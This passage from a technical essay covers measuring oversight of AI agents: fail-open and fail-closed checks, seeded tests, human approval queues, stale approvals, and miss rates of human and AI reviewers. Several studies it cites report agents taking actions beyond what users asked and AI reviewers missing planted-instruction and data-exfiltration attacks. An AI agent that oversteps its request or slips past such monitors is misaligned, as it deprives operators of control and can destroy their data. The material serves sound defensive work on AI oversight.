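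Failing open is also easier to defend when a later check can find and undo the mistake. Kubernetes recommends it for webhooks that modify requests, if a validating check examines the final result before the change takes effect. Styra, which makes policy-management software, describes scanning the system afterwards for anything the rules should have kept out. Such a scan can find a server with the wrong settings, but it doesn't help recover a deleted database.

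A company can set different policies for different actions. An example in the Kubernetes documentation uses two webhooks that can share one service. One fails open for most changes, and the other fails closed for changes to people's permissions. The cost-cutting agent's reviewer could similarly fail open for test servers and closed for deletions. The company could also escalate actions without a verdict to the engineer on duty, which would raise the week's escalations from 40 to 45 and make human approvals take longer.

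The company has to measure the drawbacks of whichever policy it chooses. If a check fails open, the company should list every action that ran without a verdict, review each one afterwards and record how long that took. If it fails closed, the company should count the stopped actions and how many later went through on a retry, and measure how long the agent's work was delayed. It should also look for people who switched off the check because they were tired of waiting.

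Failing closed stops more actions as the number of checks grows. Tallam's design stops an action unless every system responsible for enforcing the decision confirms it. If four systems each respond 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, about 40 of every 10,000 actions will stop because at least one system did not respond.

### Heartbeats and known-bad requests

Missing verdicts reveal a broken check only after an agent requests a review. At 800 reviews a week, the example company's reviewer gets a request about every 13 minutes on average, but it may get none for hours on a quiet night. A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. The monitoring system raises an alarm when the heartbeats stop, so it can detect a failure before an agent needs the check.

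Kubernetes does something similar with probes, which regularly test whether a program has started, is still working and is ready to receive requests, and it counts the results of each kind. A program can pass all these tests without enforcing the right rules, because someone may have switched a rule off or the program may not have received the latest rules. Styra's software can detect missed updates, because it reports an error if a rule engine has not updated its rules within five minutes.

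A scheduled seeded test covers more of the process. For example, every ten minutes the company's software could send a request that should be denied, such as one to delete a dummy database that the rules protect. If the request takes the same route as the agent's real requests, a denial shows that the check is reachable, has the relevant rule and can return a verdict.

A denial is not enough if the check fails closed, because a completely broken check would also stop the request. The test should therefore confirm that the record contains a genuine verdict, and it should include a harmless request that the check ought to approve:

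| Known-bad request | Harmless request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Approved | The check is working |
| Stopped | Stopped | The check has failed closed or is far too strict |
| Runs | Runs | The check has failed open, is in log-only mode or has lost a rule |
| Runs | Stopped | The rules or the test itself contain a serious mistake |

A test every ten minutes would expose a reviewer failure after the agent had taken only about ten actions. Waiting for real denials to stop would take much longer. The AI reviewer denies about two actions a day, so even when it is working, there is roughly a 12 percent chance that it denies nothing in a day. An operator would need to wait two days for the chance of seeing no denials from a working reviewer to fall below 2 percent.

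These requests add little load to a guardrail but can add a lot to an AI reviewer. Sending one known-bad request every ten minutes would add 1,008 reviews a week, more than the 800 real ones. Sending one every hour would add only 168, but a failure could go unnoticed for longer. The company should label these requests in its records and exclude them from its ordinary metrics. Otherwise, even hourly tests would raise the AI reviewer's weekly denials from 15 to 183.

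## Changes waiting for human approval

A person may take hours to review an action or never answer, while 30 seconds is slow for an AI reviewer. In the example week, the AI reviewer escalated 40 actions to the engineer on duty. Engineers approved 30 of them and rejected 4, and the other 6 expired.

### Five measures of the queue

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number pending | Escalated actions with no decision yet | 4 on Wednesday at noon |
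| Age of the oldest | How long the oldest pending request has waited | 7 hours |
| Approval latency | Time from escalation to a person's decision | 29 min 35 s for the "orders-archive" deletion |
| Expiry rate | Share of escalated actions that expire undecided | 6 of 40, or 15% |
| Escalation rate | Share of proposed actions that go to a person | 40 of 10,000, or 0.4% |

Queue length and average approval latency can both be misleading. A queue of three requests looks short even if one has been waiting for three weeks. Approval latency leaves that request out too, because it is recorded only when someone decides on a request. When an engineer clears several old requests, average latency rises even as the queue improves.

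A product's limits can hide a backlog. Overslash, a tool that manages agents' permissions, lets each agent have at most three pending approvals and drops the oldest when a fourth arrives. The number pending therefore stays at three or fewer per agent, however many requests go unanswered, and each drop lowers the age of the oldest pending request. A company using such a tool should count dropped requests as expired.

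Approval latency is the time before anyone opens a request plus the time spent deciding. A long wait before opening suggests that too few approvers are available, while a long decision suggests that the request lacks information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time approvers spend on each request. Very short decisions may mean that nobody read the request, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses latency as evidence about human approval only together with measures such as edit and rejection rates.

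### Requests that nobody answers

Only 34 of the 40 requests have an approval latency. Suppose that requests expire after eight staffed hours, meaning hours when an engineer is on duty to answer them. Averaging the 34 leaves out the six longest waits of the week. The remedy is the one for AI reviewers that time out, which is to count each unanswered request as "at least this long":

| Measure | 34 decided requests | All 40 requests |
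|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 hours | At least 3.3 hours |
| Median | 1.6 hours | 2 hours |
| 90th percentile | 5.5 hours | More than 8 hours |

A stricter expiry limit makes the left-hand column look better. With a four-hour limit, six more requests would expire, and the average over the remaining 28 would fall to 1.6 hours.

Requests that are still pending are harder to include, because each has waited a different length of time. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, handles this. Suppose that engineers decided three requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and that two others are still pending after 3 and 6 hours. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, updates the share still waiting each time a decision occurs:

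| Hours since escalation | Requests known to have waited this long | Decided at this point | Estimated share that take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The request that has been pending for three hours is included in the first two rows but not after that, because nobody knows whether it will still be pending at four hours. The estimated median is four hours, twice the median of the three decided requests. Five requests are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for 500.

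The method assumes that requests drop out for reasons unrelated to how long a decision would have taken. This is reasonable for requests that are still pending only because they are recent, but it fails if the agent tends to withdraw difficult requests.

### Why a few more requests can cause long waits

Suppose for now that all 40 requests arrive during the 40 staffed hours of the week, an average of one an hour. The engineer on duty has other work and can decide 1.25 requests an hour, or one every 48 minutes. The average request still takes four hours from arrival to decision, even though the engineer has spare capacity.

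Let *λ* be the number of requests arriving per hour, *μ* the number the engineer can decide per hour, *L* the average number pending and *T* the average time from escalation to decision. A new request finds *L* requests ahead of it on average, and the engineer has to decide all of those and then the new one, at 1/*μ* hours each:

*T* = (*L* + 1)/*μ*

Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, says that *L* = *λT*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

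*T* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

With *μ* = 1.25 and *λ* = 1, *T* is 4 hours and *L* is 4 requests. What matters is the gap between capacity and demand, so a small rise in demand can have a large effect:

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity used | Average time to decision | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60% | 2 hours | 1.5 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 hours | 4 |
| 1.15 | 92% | 10 hours | 11.5 |
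| 1.25 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 1 to 1.15 requests an hour adds only six requests a week, but it makes the average wait two and a half times as long. The queue would take many weeks to reach its new average length, so waits would be much shorter in the first week or two than later.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a capped review queue for AI output, uses Little's law to estimate the wait as the backlog divided by the number of decisions per hour. If 12 requests are pending and engineers decide one an hour, a new request should wait about 12 hours. The law holds for almost any stable queue, so the estimate is useful even without a cap.

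The formula for *T* needs stronger assumptions: a single engineer, requests that arrive at random and never expire, and decision times that follow an exponential distribution, where most are short and a few are very long. If one request arrived every hour on the hour and each decision took exactly 48 minutes, no request would have to queue. If arrivals were random but every decision took 48 minutes, the average time from request to decision would be 2.4 hours. Expiry also shortens the real queue, because expired requests no longer need a decision. Without expiry, the model predicts that about 14 percent of requests would take longer than eight hours.

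Agents can resubmit requests that were rejected or expired. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a human team that checks AI output, and counts rework as additional tasks entering the queue. In that model, AI can reduce the human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. If one in ten of the engineer's decisions leads the agent to submit a new request, one original request an hour becomes a total of 1.11 requests an hour, and the average time to a decision rises from 4 hours to 7.2.

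### Nights and weekends

The agent works around the clock, but the engineers work from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. If the 40 requests arrive evenly over all 168 hours of the week, about 30 arrive when nobody is on duty. Across all 40 requests, the average wait until an engineer is on duty is about 15 hours.

About 15 requests pile up between Friday evening and Monday morning. The engineer, making 1.25 decisions an hour while new requests arrive, would not catch up until Wednesday afternoon. A weekly average would hide this pattern, so the company should also chart the number of requests pending at the start of each day.

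The effect of the expiry limit depends heavily on whether it counts clock hours or staffed hours. With a limit of eight clock hours, 52 percent of requests would expire before any engineer arrived. The company should record latency both ways, because a request made on Friday at 16:30 and approved on Monday at 9:30 has waited one staffed hour but 65 clock hours. Staffed hours measure the engineer's speed more fairly, while clock hours measure how long the agent and the production system waited.

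### Idle agents and wider permissions

An agent that stops at every approval request sits idle until the decision, which is why CNCF lists approval latency among its signals. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an alternative in which the agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and works on other tasks. The software saves the exact request and resumes it after the decision. Under this design, approval latency overstates the agent's idle time, so a company should separately record the time the agent had nothing else to do.

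For the cost-cutting agent, the direct cost of delay is small. If the idle database costs $2 an hour, a four-hour wait costs $8 and a wait from Friday to Monday costs $130. Delay would be far more expensive for an agent that repairs outages.

A less visible problem is that people may widen the agent's permissions to avoid the wait. Plenty of evidence shows that people reduce prompts. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, although they also interrupt agents more often. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the open-source agent now runs commands on its host computer without approval prompts unless the user tightens the settings. But neither example shows that slow answers are the cause, since people may simply be tired of frequent questions.

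A company can check whether delays lead people to add rules that allow actions without approval by recording the date of each new rule. If the rules tend to follow long waits, delay is probably contributing. The dates also help explain improvements, because a rule allowing all deletions of test databases can reduce pending approvals and latency just as faster reviews would.

### Approvals that no longer fit the system

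For example, the agent asks on Friday at 16:30 to delete a database that has received no queries for a month. On Saturday a developer connects a new application to it. On Monday at 9:30 the engineer reads "no queries for a month" and approves the request, and the software deletes a database that is now in use. Log matching would not reveal the problem, as with the bank transfers in the tests by Deng and colleagues.

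Conditions can change between a request for approval and the approved action. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls the result a stale approval and gives a budget example. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and a 1-credit transfer is waiting for a person's approval. If another 1-credit transfer goes through in the meantime, carrying out the approved one brings the team's spending to 11 credits, over its limit. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) lists similar changes in cloud infrastructure, such as another process altering network access rules or shutting down the target machine.

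Age at execution is the time from when the agent read the relevant facts to when the action runs. Unlike approval latency, it includes any delay after the decision. The longer it is, the more likely the facts are to have changed. For example, if dormant databases come back into use about once every 90 days on average, the chance of this happening is about 0.2 percent over four hours and 3 percent over 65 hours.

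The other measure is the share of approved actions for which the software re-checks the facts just before running them. It is useful only if the re-check covers the right facts. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a live test in which one agent session asked to change a file, and a second session updated the file while the request was pending. Before making the requested change, the software re-checked the user, the file's location, the type of operation and the permissions version. It did not check whether the file had changed, and it overwrote the newer content. The test was a single run, so it shows only that this failure can occur.

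*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of re-check on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. The researchers changed the data between the agent's read and its write. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit field, did not. Blocking the action whenever the record's version had changed prevented every unsafe write in the main tests, but it also blocked 80 percent of the actions that were still safe. Checking the conditions that the action's safety depended on, such as "this copy has passed validation," prevented every unsafe write and blocked none of the safe ones.

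The condition check ran in the same database operation as the write. When the software checked first and wrote in a separate step, 45.5 percent of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. The researchers had timed every change to fall between the two steps, so this is a worst case. In practice, a check one second before a deletion would catch most changes made over a weekend.

Zheng and colleagues also found two weaknesses that a high re-check rate would hide. The condition check missed all five hazards that its conditions did not cover. When the version check used the version number in the AI model's request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen. There were no unsafe writes when the check used the number that the software had recorded itself.

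A single database operation may not be able to check whether a database is idle, because that depends on query logs and other systems. The company could instead block new connections, wait a day and delete the database only if nothing has failed.

A re-check can also waste the approver's work. Peng measures this with the approval invalidation rate, the share of pending approvals that lose their basis before they take effect. In a simulated workload, re-checking invalidated every pending approval, while holding or reserving the budget during the wait invalidated none. The workload included competing transfers that used up the same budget, so the 100 percent rate doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

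Holding makes other work on the same budget wait for the person's decision. The decision took about a second in Peng's tests but would take four hours in the example company. A reservation sets aside the money immediately, and any transfer that would need it fails right away. Reservations suit budgets and stock. For a database, the company could use a hold that stops anyone from connecting a new application while a deletion is pending.

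An approval can lapse automatically when the conditions it was based on change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that ties each approval to the state of the system at the time. If a company approves an invoice for payment and then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorizes the payment.

### Approval timeouts in current products

Documented time limits for approval range from minutes to weeks. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, which covers an older version of its software for company servers, says that a job awaiting approval fails automatically after 30 days. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* allows seven days to approve an expense, though developers can change the limit. Chat SDK's *Approvals*, a guide for building chatbots, says a request can wait for days, even if the software restarts. Limits this long let requests stay open over a holiday, but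 an infrastructure change approved after 30 days needs a thorough re-check.

Overslash also requires an action to run within 15 minutes of approval, which prevents an old approval from being used unexpectedly. This limit doesn't help if the facts were already three days old when the person approved the action.

In OpenClaw, a request that times out appears as a denial, with the timeout as the reason. If timeouts in the example week were counted as denials, the number of human rejections would rise from 4 to 10.

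*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes basing the time limit for approval on the action's "reversibility window," the period in which someone can undo it without the cost growing. If no person can answer within that window, the software denies the action. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds. The example company could not meet such a limit because, even with no queue, an engineer who takes 48 minutes on average to decide a request would decide only about 19 percent of them within ten minutes.

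Besanson compares the window with the expected wait, but many requests can still wait too long when the average is acceptable. In the queue with a four-hour average, about one request in seven takes longer than eight hours. Reversibility is also an odd basis for the limit, because a pending action has nothing to undo. It seems more relevant to consider how long the facts behind the request are likely to stay true.

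### Ways to shorten the wait

The company has several ways to reduce the wait, and each affects the measures differently. The times below come from the simple queue model, with one request per staffed hour:

| Remedy | Effect on waiting | How the numbers can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter expiry limit | Nothing waits longer than the limit | Average latency falls because slow requests drop out |
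| Deletions first | 1.6 hours for deletions, 4.8 for the rest | The overall average stays at 4 hours |
| Two review sessions a day | Each request waits for the next session | Many decisions share almost the same time |
| Second engineer | Average falls from 4 hours to 57 minutes | Staffed hours leave out the nights |
| A quarter fewer escalations | Average falls from 4 hours to 2 | Risky actions may be going ahead unseen |

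The row on deletions assumes that they make up a quarter of requests. Deciding deletion requests first makes sense because stale approvals are most dangerous when the action is irreversible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and setting a maximum load per approver in each risk tier. When requests exceed that maximum, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add approvers.

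Reviewing requests in batches saves the engineer from switching between tasks and makes similar requests easier to notice. If review sessions are four staffed hours apart, a request waits an average of two staffed hours before anyone looks at it. If the software combines ten deletions into one request, the company should still count ten actions, or the escalation rate will appear to fall.

A second engineer helps so much because two people are rarely busy at once. In the model, both can approve any request, but in practice this depends on their permissions. Microsoft says that only administrators of an Azure SRE Agent can approve its actions, so a colleague without that role adds no cover. Day shifts on Saturday and Sunday would cut the 15-hour average wait for someone to arrive by about 10 hours, because most of the wait comes from the weekend. Covering weeknights would cut the average by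 only about 3 hours and would mean about four requests a night. Waking an engineer to delete an idle server is hardly worthwhile, so the company could reserve night calls for urgent repairs and leave other requests until morning.

Older research on software releases is relevant to whether fewer approvals would be harmful. DORA, a research program on software delivery, reported in 2019 that approval by outside managers or change boards slowed delivery. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says the research found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, also reported no correlation between outside approval and the rate of failed changes.

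DORA's findings date from a time when people wrote and released the changes. They are also correlations, and companies with fragile systems may have been more likely to require outside approval. DORA still recommended review, preferably by a close colleague and backed by automated tests. An engineer who knows the database is more like that colleague than like an outside board. DORA's suggested measures still apply to agents: the share of changes that need manual approval and the time they spend waiting for it, broken down by risk.

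### Keeping the escalation rate within a band

Tallam proposes keeping the escalation rate within a target band instead of minimizing it. Too few escalations let actions with serious consequences go ahead without a person seeing them, while too many exhaust the reviewers. Tallam does not give numbers for the band, because the best rate depends on the company's policies and the threats it faces.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to look for the safest rate. An automated guard scored 125 coding-agent actions for risk, and a simulated person reviewed the ones it escalated. That person made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then became steadily less reliable:

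| Reviews before fatigue | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, escalating everything was always worse than escalating somewhat less. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumption that people tire, and no human reviewers took part. The rates do not carry over to the cost-cutting agent, because Turan chose mostly difficult actions and two-thirds of the actions called for approval or blocking. The simulation supports an upper limit on escalation but not any particular value for it.

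If the example company wants engineers to decide 95 percent of requests within eight staffed hours, the queue model gives a limit of 35 requests a week, or 0.35 percent of the agent's actions, which is below the current 40 requests. The maximum percentage must also fall as the agent does more work. At 20,000 actions a week, a rate of 0.4 percent would produce two requests per staffed hour, well above the engineer's capacity of 1.25. *Flow-by-Flow* derives the general rule that, with fixed capacity, the share of cases that people review must shrink in proportion to the growth in demand.

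The lower limit on the escalation rate has to come from the actions that people did not see. Suppose engineers examine 100 of the 740 actions that the AI reviewer approved and find 3 that they would have wanted to decide themselves. That suggests about 22 such actions a week. Sending those to engineers too would raise the number of requests from 40 to 62. One engineer can decide only 50 in a 40-hour week, so no escalation rate would satisfy both limits. The company would have to add approvers, block some kinds of action or give the agent less to do.

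## How often reviewers approve what they should stop

A company that adds approvers gets faster verdicts, but some may be wrong. A verdict is wrong if the reviewer approves an action they should have stopped or denies one they should have allowed. Missing verdicts are easier to find than wrong ones, because they leave an error, a timeout or a review that started but never finished. A wrong approval produces the same record as a correct one. In the fields that Kubernetes proposes, both appear as "allow" and "success."

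The engineer on duty approved the deletion of "orders-archive," believing that finance no longer used it. If the engineer was mistaken, the decision record will still show an approval, a reason and a successful deletion, even after finance asks where the data went. People notice wrong denials more often, because the agent's task stays unfinished and someone may complain.

Airport security has the same problem. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* divides screeners' decisions into four outcomes, depending on whether a bag contains a threat and whether the screener thinks it does. For an agent's actions, the outcomes are:

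| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer denies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable action | Correct approval | Mistaken denial |
| Dangerous action | Wrong approval | Correct denial |

The log shows how many actions a reviewer approved and denied, but not how many of each were dangerous. Both of those numbers are needed to calculate the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer approves. Suppose 7 of the AI reviewer's 740 approvals in the example week were wrong. That is less than 1 percent of its approvals, but it correctly denied only 4 dangerous actions, so its miss rate would be 7 out of 11, or 64 percent.

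A miss rate also needs a false-deny rate beside it, because a reviewer that denies everything misses nothing.

### Approval rates

The log doesn't contain the miss rate, which is how often reviewers approve actions they should stop, so operators may use the approval rate instead. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggested that many users approve by reflex. The figure doesn't confirm this, because careful reviewers would approve nearly as many requests if most were harmless.

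Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users reject 3 percent of the harmless ones for unrelated reasons, such as preferring another method. A user who catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests will approve 96.9 percent of all requests, while a user who catches 5 percent will approve 97.0 percent.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, so they do read some of what it shows them and are willing to say no. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a request to run one command, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better plan. The comparison makes it more plausible that users approve commands reflexively, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they approve.

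Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's figure rose from 93 percent in March 2026 to 97 percent, which could reflect growing reviewer fatigue, fewer objectionable requests from the agent, or a change in which actions trigger a prompt.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate explanations of this kind using pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone reviews before they are added. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22 percent between people's first tenth of reviews and their last.

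The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period. Approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell, so reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation, meaning that people pay less attention to something the more often they see it. But they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during those months, so the code may have improved. That would also explain the drop in comments, because reviewers who find fewer faults approve more and comment less.

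This uncertainty matters when software learns from approvals. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If the cost-cutting agent's company turned every frequently approved action into an allow rule, the agent could take actions without review that an engineer had approved only because they were tired.

### Rejections and edits

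A rejection shows that someone did more than click "approve," but not that they caught a dangerous action. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read through 353 rejected pull requests from AI agents to find out why people had turned them down:

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test | 126 | 35.7% |
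| Workflow, such as a duplicate or an abandoned task | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Even among the 236 rejections with a visible reason, the agent had clearly failed in only 53 percent. Likewise, engineers may have rejected one of the four actions in the example week because a colleague had already deleted the server. Requiring a reason for each rejection would help identify such cases. It could also separate "not this action" from "not this whole approach," a distinction that Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to make.

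The edit rate is the share of approved actions that the reviewer changed before approving. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 accepted pull requests. In 15.4 percent, a reviewer prompted the agent to revise its work or made changes personally. Another 79.1 percent showed no such involvement, though a reviewer may have read them carefully, found nothing wrong and left no trace.

The edit rate also depends on where the work takes place. Reviewers were involved in 29 of 49 accepted pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, but only 1 of 167 from Codex. Peralta and colleagues link such differences partly to the projects' own practices, such as stricter automated tests. A company should therefore compare two engineers' edit rates only if they handle similar requests. The edit rate is of little use for many infrastructure actions, such as deleting a database, because the requests contain little to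 edit.

Both pull-request studies use the same public dataset of popular open-source projects, where a bad change is usually easier to reverse than a deletion in production.

### Decision time

Approval latency is a poor measure of attention because it includes time in the queue. Among the people Yu and colleagues followed, the median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while comments fell. Most of the extra time was probably spent waiting.

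Even the time between opening a request and answering it is hard to interpret. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposed actions each. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Median decision time | Unsafe actions approved | Acceptable actions approved |
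|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact values in the tool call as well | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Original instructions and full history as well | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

In the first three rows, people took longer and made fewer wrong approvals as they received more information. In the last row, they were faster than with the full history and apparently more accurate. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

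An approver may take a long time because they are reading carefully or because the display is confusing, and either could satisfy a rule that approvers spend at least 30 seconds on each request. Very short decisions are still a warning sign.

Some of the unsafe actions broke the user's instructions only when combined with earlier steps, which the two simpler displays did not show. If engineers approve too many dangerous actions, the company should check whether the approval request includes the facts they need before blaming them for inattention.

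More elaborate measures of attention have similar limits. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, cursor movements and heart signals of 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes returned faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault while feeling highly confident. Some had been active throughout but had run only generic checks that could not reveal the problem.

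Reviewing code carefully does not guarantee that a developer will review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. This habit was more common among developers who had heard of risky practices or of past security and privacy incidents. The developers were not a representative sample and described their own habits, but the results are a reason for companies to measure action approval separately from code review.

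### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring wrong approvals directly requires knowing the right answer in advance. Anthropic ran such a test in an experiment it published on August 7, 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

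The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The AI reviewer in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the testers, this is √(0.136 × 0.864/1,053), or about 1.06 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of their share, from about 11.5 to 15.7 percent.

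The same formula gives 87 to 91 percent for the AI reviewer, but this range may be too narrow. The formula treats the commands as 1,053 independent tests, but an AI reviewer is likely to give the same answer each time a command is repeated. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used.

Anthropic also reports that the AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the AI reviewer allowed. The other figures follow from the totals:

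| | Tester denied | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the AI reviewer, they would have stopped 943 of those that should have been stopped, or 89.6 percent. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the AI reviewer would have stopped alone. People who approve requests this readily catch few of the commands an AI reviewer wrongly approves.

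The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect fatigue, but it may also reflect differences between testers, because each one saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

### How far the experiment applies to production

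The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so destroying a database would have had no consequences for them. An engineer who has to repair the damage has more reason to read the prompt and knows the system better. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Even if engineers caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own systems as the testers did, they would still miss 46 percent.

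Anthropic sells the AI reviewer and used the result to support making it the default. The vendor recorded the decisions, but the commands chosen could still favor the AI reviewer if they closely matched the dangers listed in its instructions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers or the AI reviewer rejected in these sessions, and readers need those false-deny rates to judge the catch rates fully.

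People did better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action individually let through about 40 percent of the seven.

Other reviewers first wrote standing rules of "allow," "ask" or "never" for types of action such as spending or deleting. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then let through about 60 percent of the actions that overstepped the request, or 148 actions, and a person had explicitly approved 133 of these.

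Yan's result probably differs from Anthropic's partly because 39 percent of the actions in Yan's experiment were bad, while Anthropic's had only one bad prompt per session. Someone who has just seen two bad requests will probably look harder at the next one. The people, tasks and prompts also differed. Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in one respect, because dangerous requests are rare in most production systems.

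Anthropic also analyzed real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026, using only those from users who allowed analysis of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4 percent among flagged sessions with AI review.

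This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but it divides by flagged sessions rather than all sessions. For example, each mode could have 10 harmful sessions out of 10,000. If the monitoring caught all 10 in each mode but flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 with AI review, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the number of flagged sessions in each mode.

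Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run under a broad allow rule without anyone seeing a prompt. The field data are consistent with the experiment's results, but they are weaker evidence about human judgment.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is consistent with the experiment if reviewers are careful and get few requests. The engineers in the example company see about eight requests a day, compared with 50 in a session in the experiment. But the testers caught only about 17 percent even early in their sessions, so a company can't assume that a short queue will make reviewers careful.

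### Miss rates of AI reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results for their AI reviewers. OpenAI reports the share of dangerous actions that its reviewer denied, which the table below converts to miss rates:

| Date in 2026 | AI reviewer | Test set | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Code | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| March | Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
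| August | Claude Code | Commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| August | Claude Code | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |
| April | Codex | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request | 9.7% |
| April | Codex | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 9.8% |
| April | Codex | MonitoringBench, hard version | 3.9% |

These figures don't show which of the two products performs better, because the test sets differ in difficulty and in what counts as dangerous. The 17 percent figure comes from real behavior, which makes it especially relevant, but with only 52 actions its 95 percent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic selected those actions from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

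The same reviewer's quick first stage missed 6.6 percent of the real actions. The second stage, which cut mistaken denials, raised the miss rate to 17 percent. An operator who adjusts an AI reviewer to reduce complaints should therefore measure its miss rate again.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 99.3 percent of planted-instruction attacks in three categories (running outside code, exposing secrets and uploading data) and 90.2 percent across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. They say most of the additional misses were actions not serious enough to block, and that researchers often judged them the same way. The broader figure is still the better starting point for a cost-cutting agent, because deletions are its main risk. On MonitoringBench, denying any action in a sequence counted as a success, which is easier than denying every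 dangerous action.

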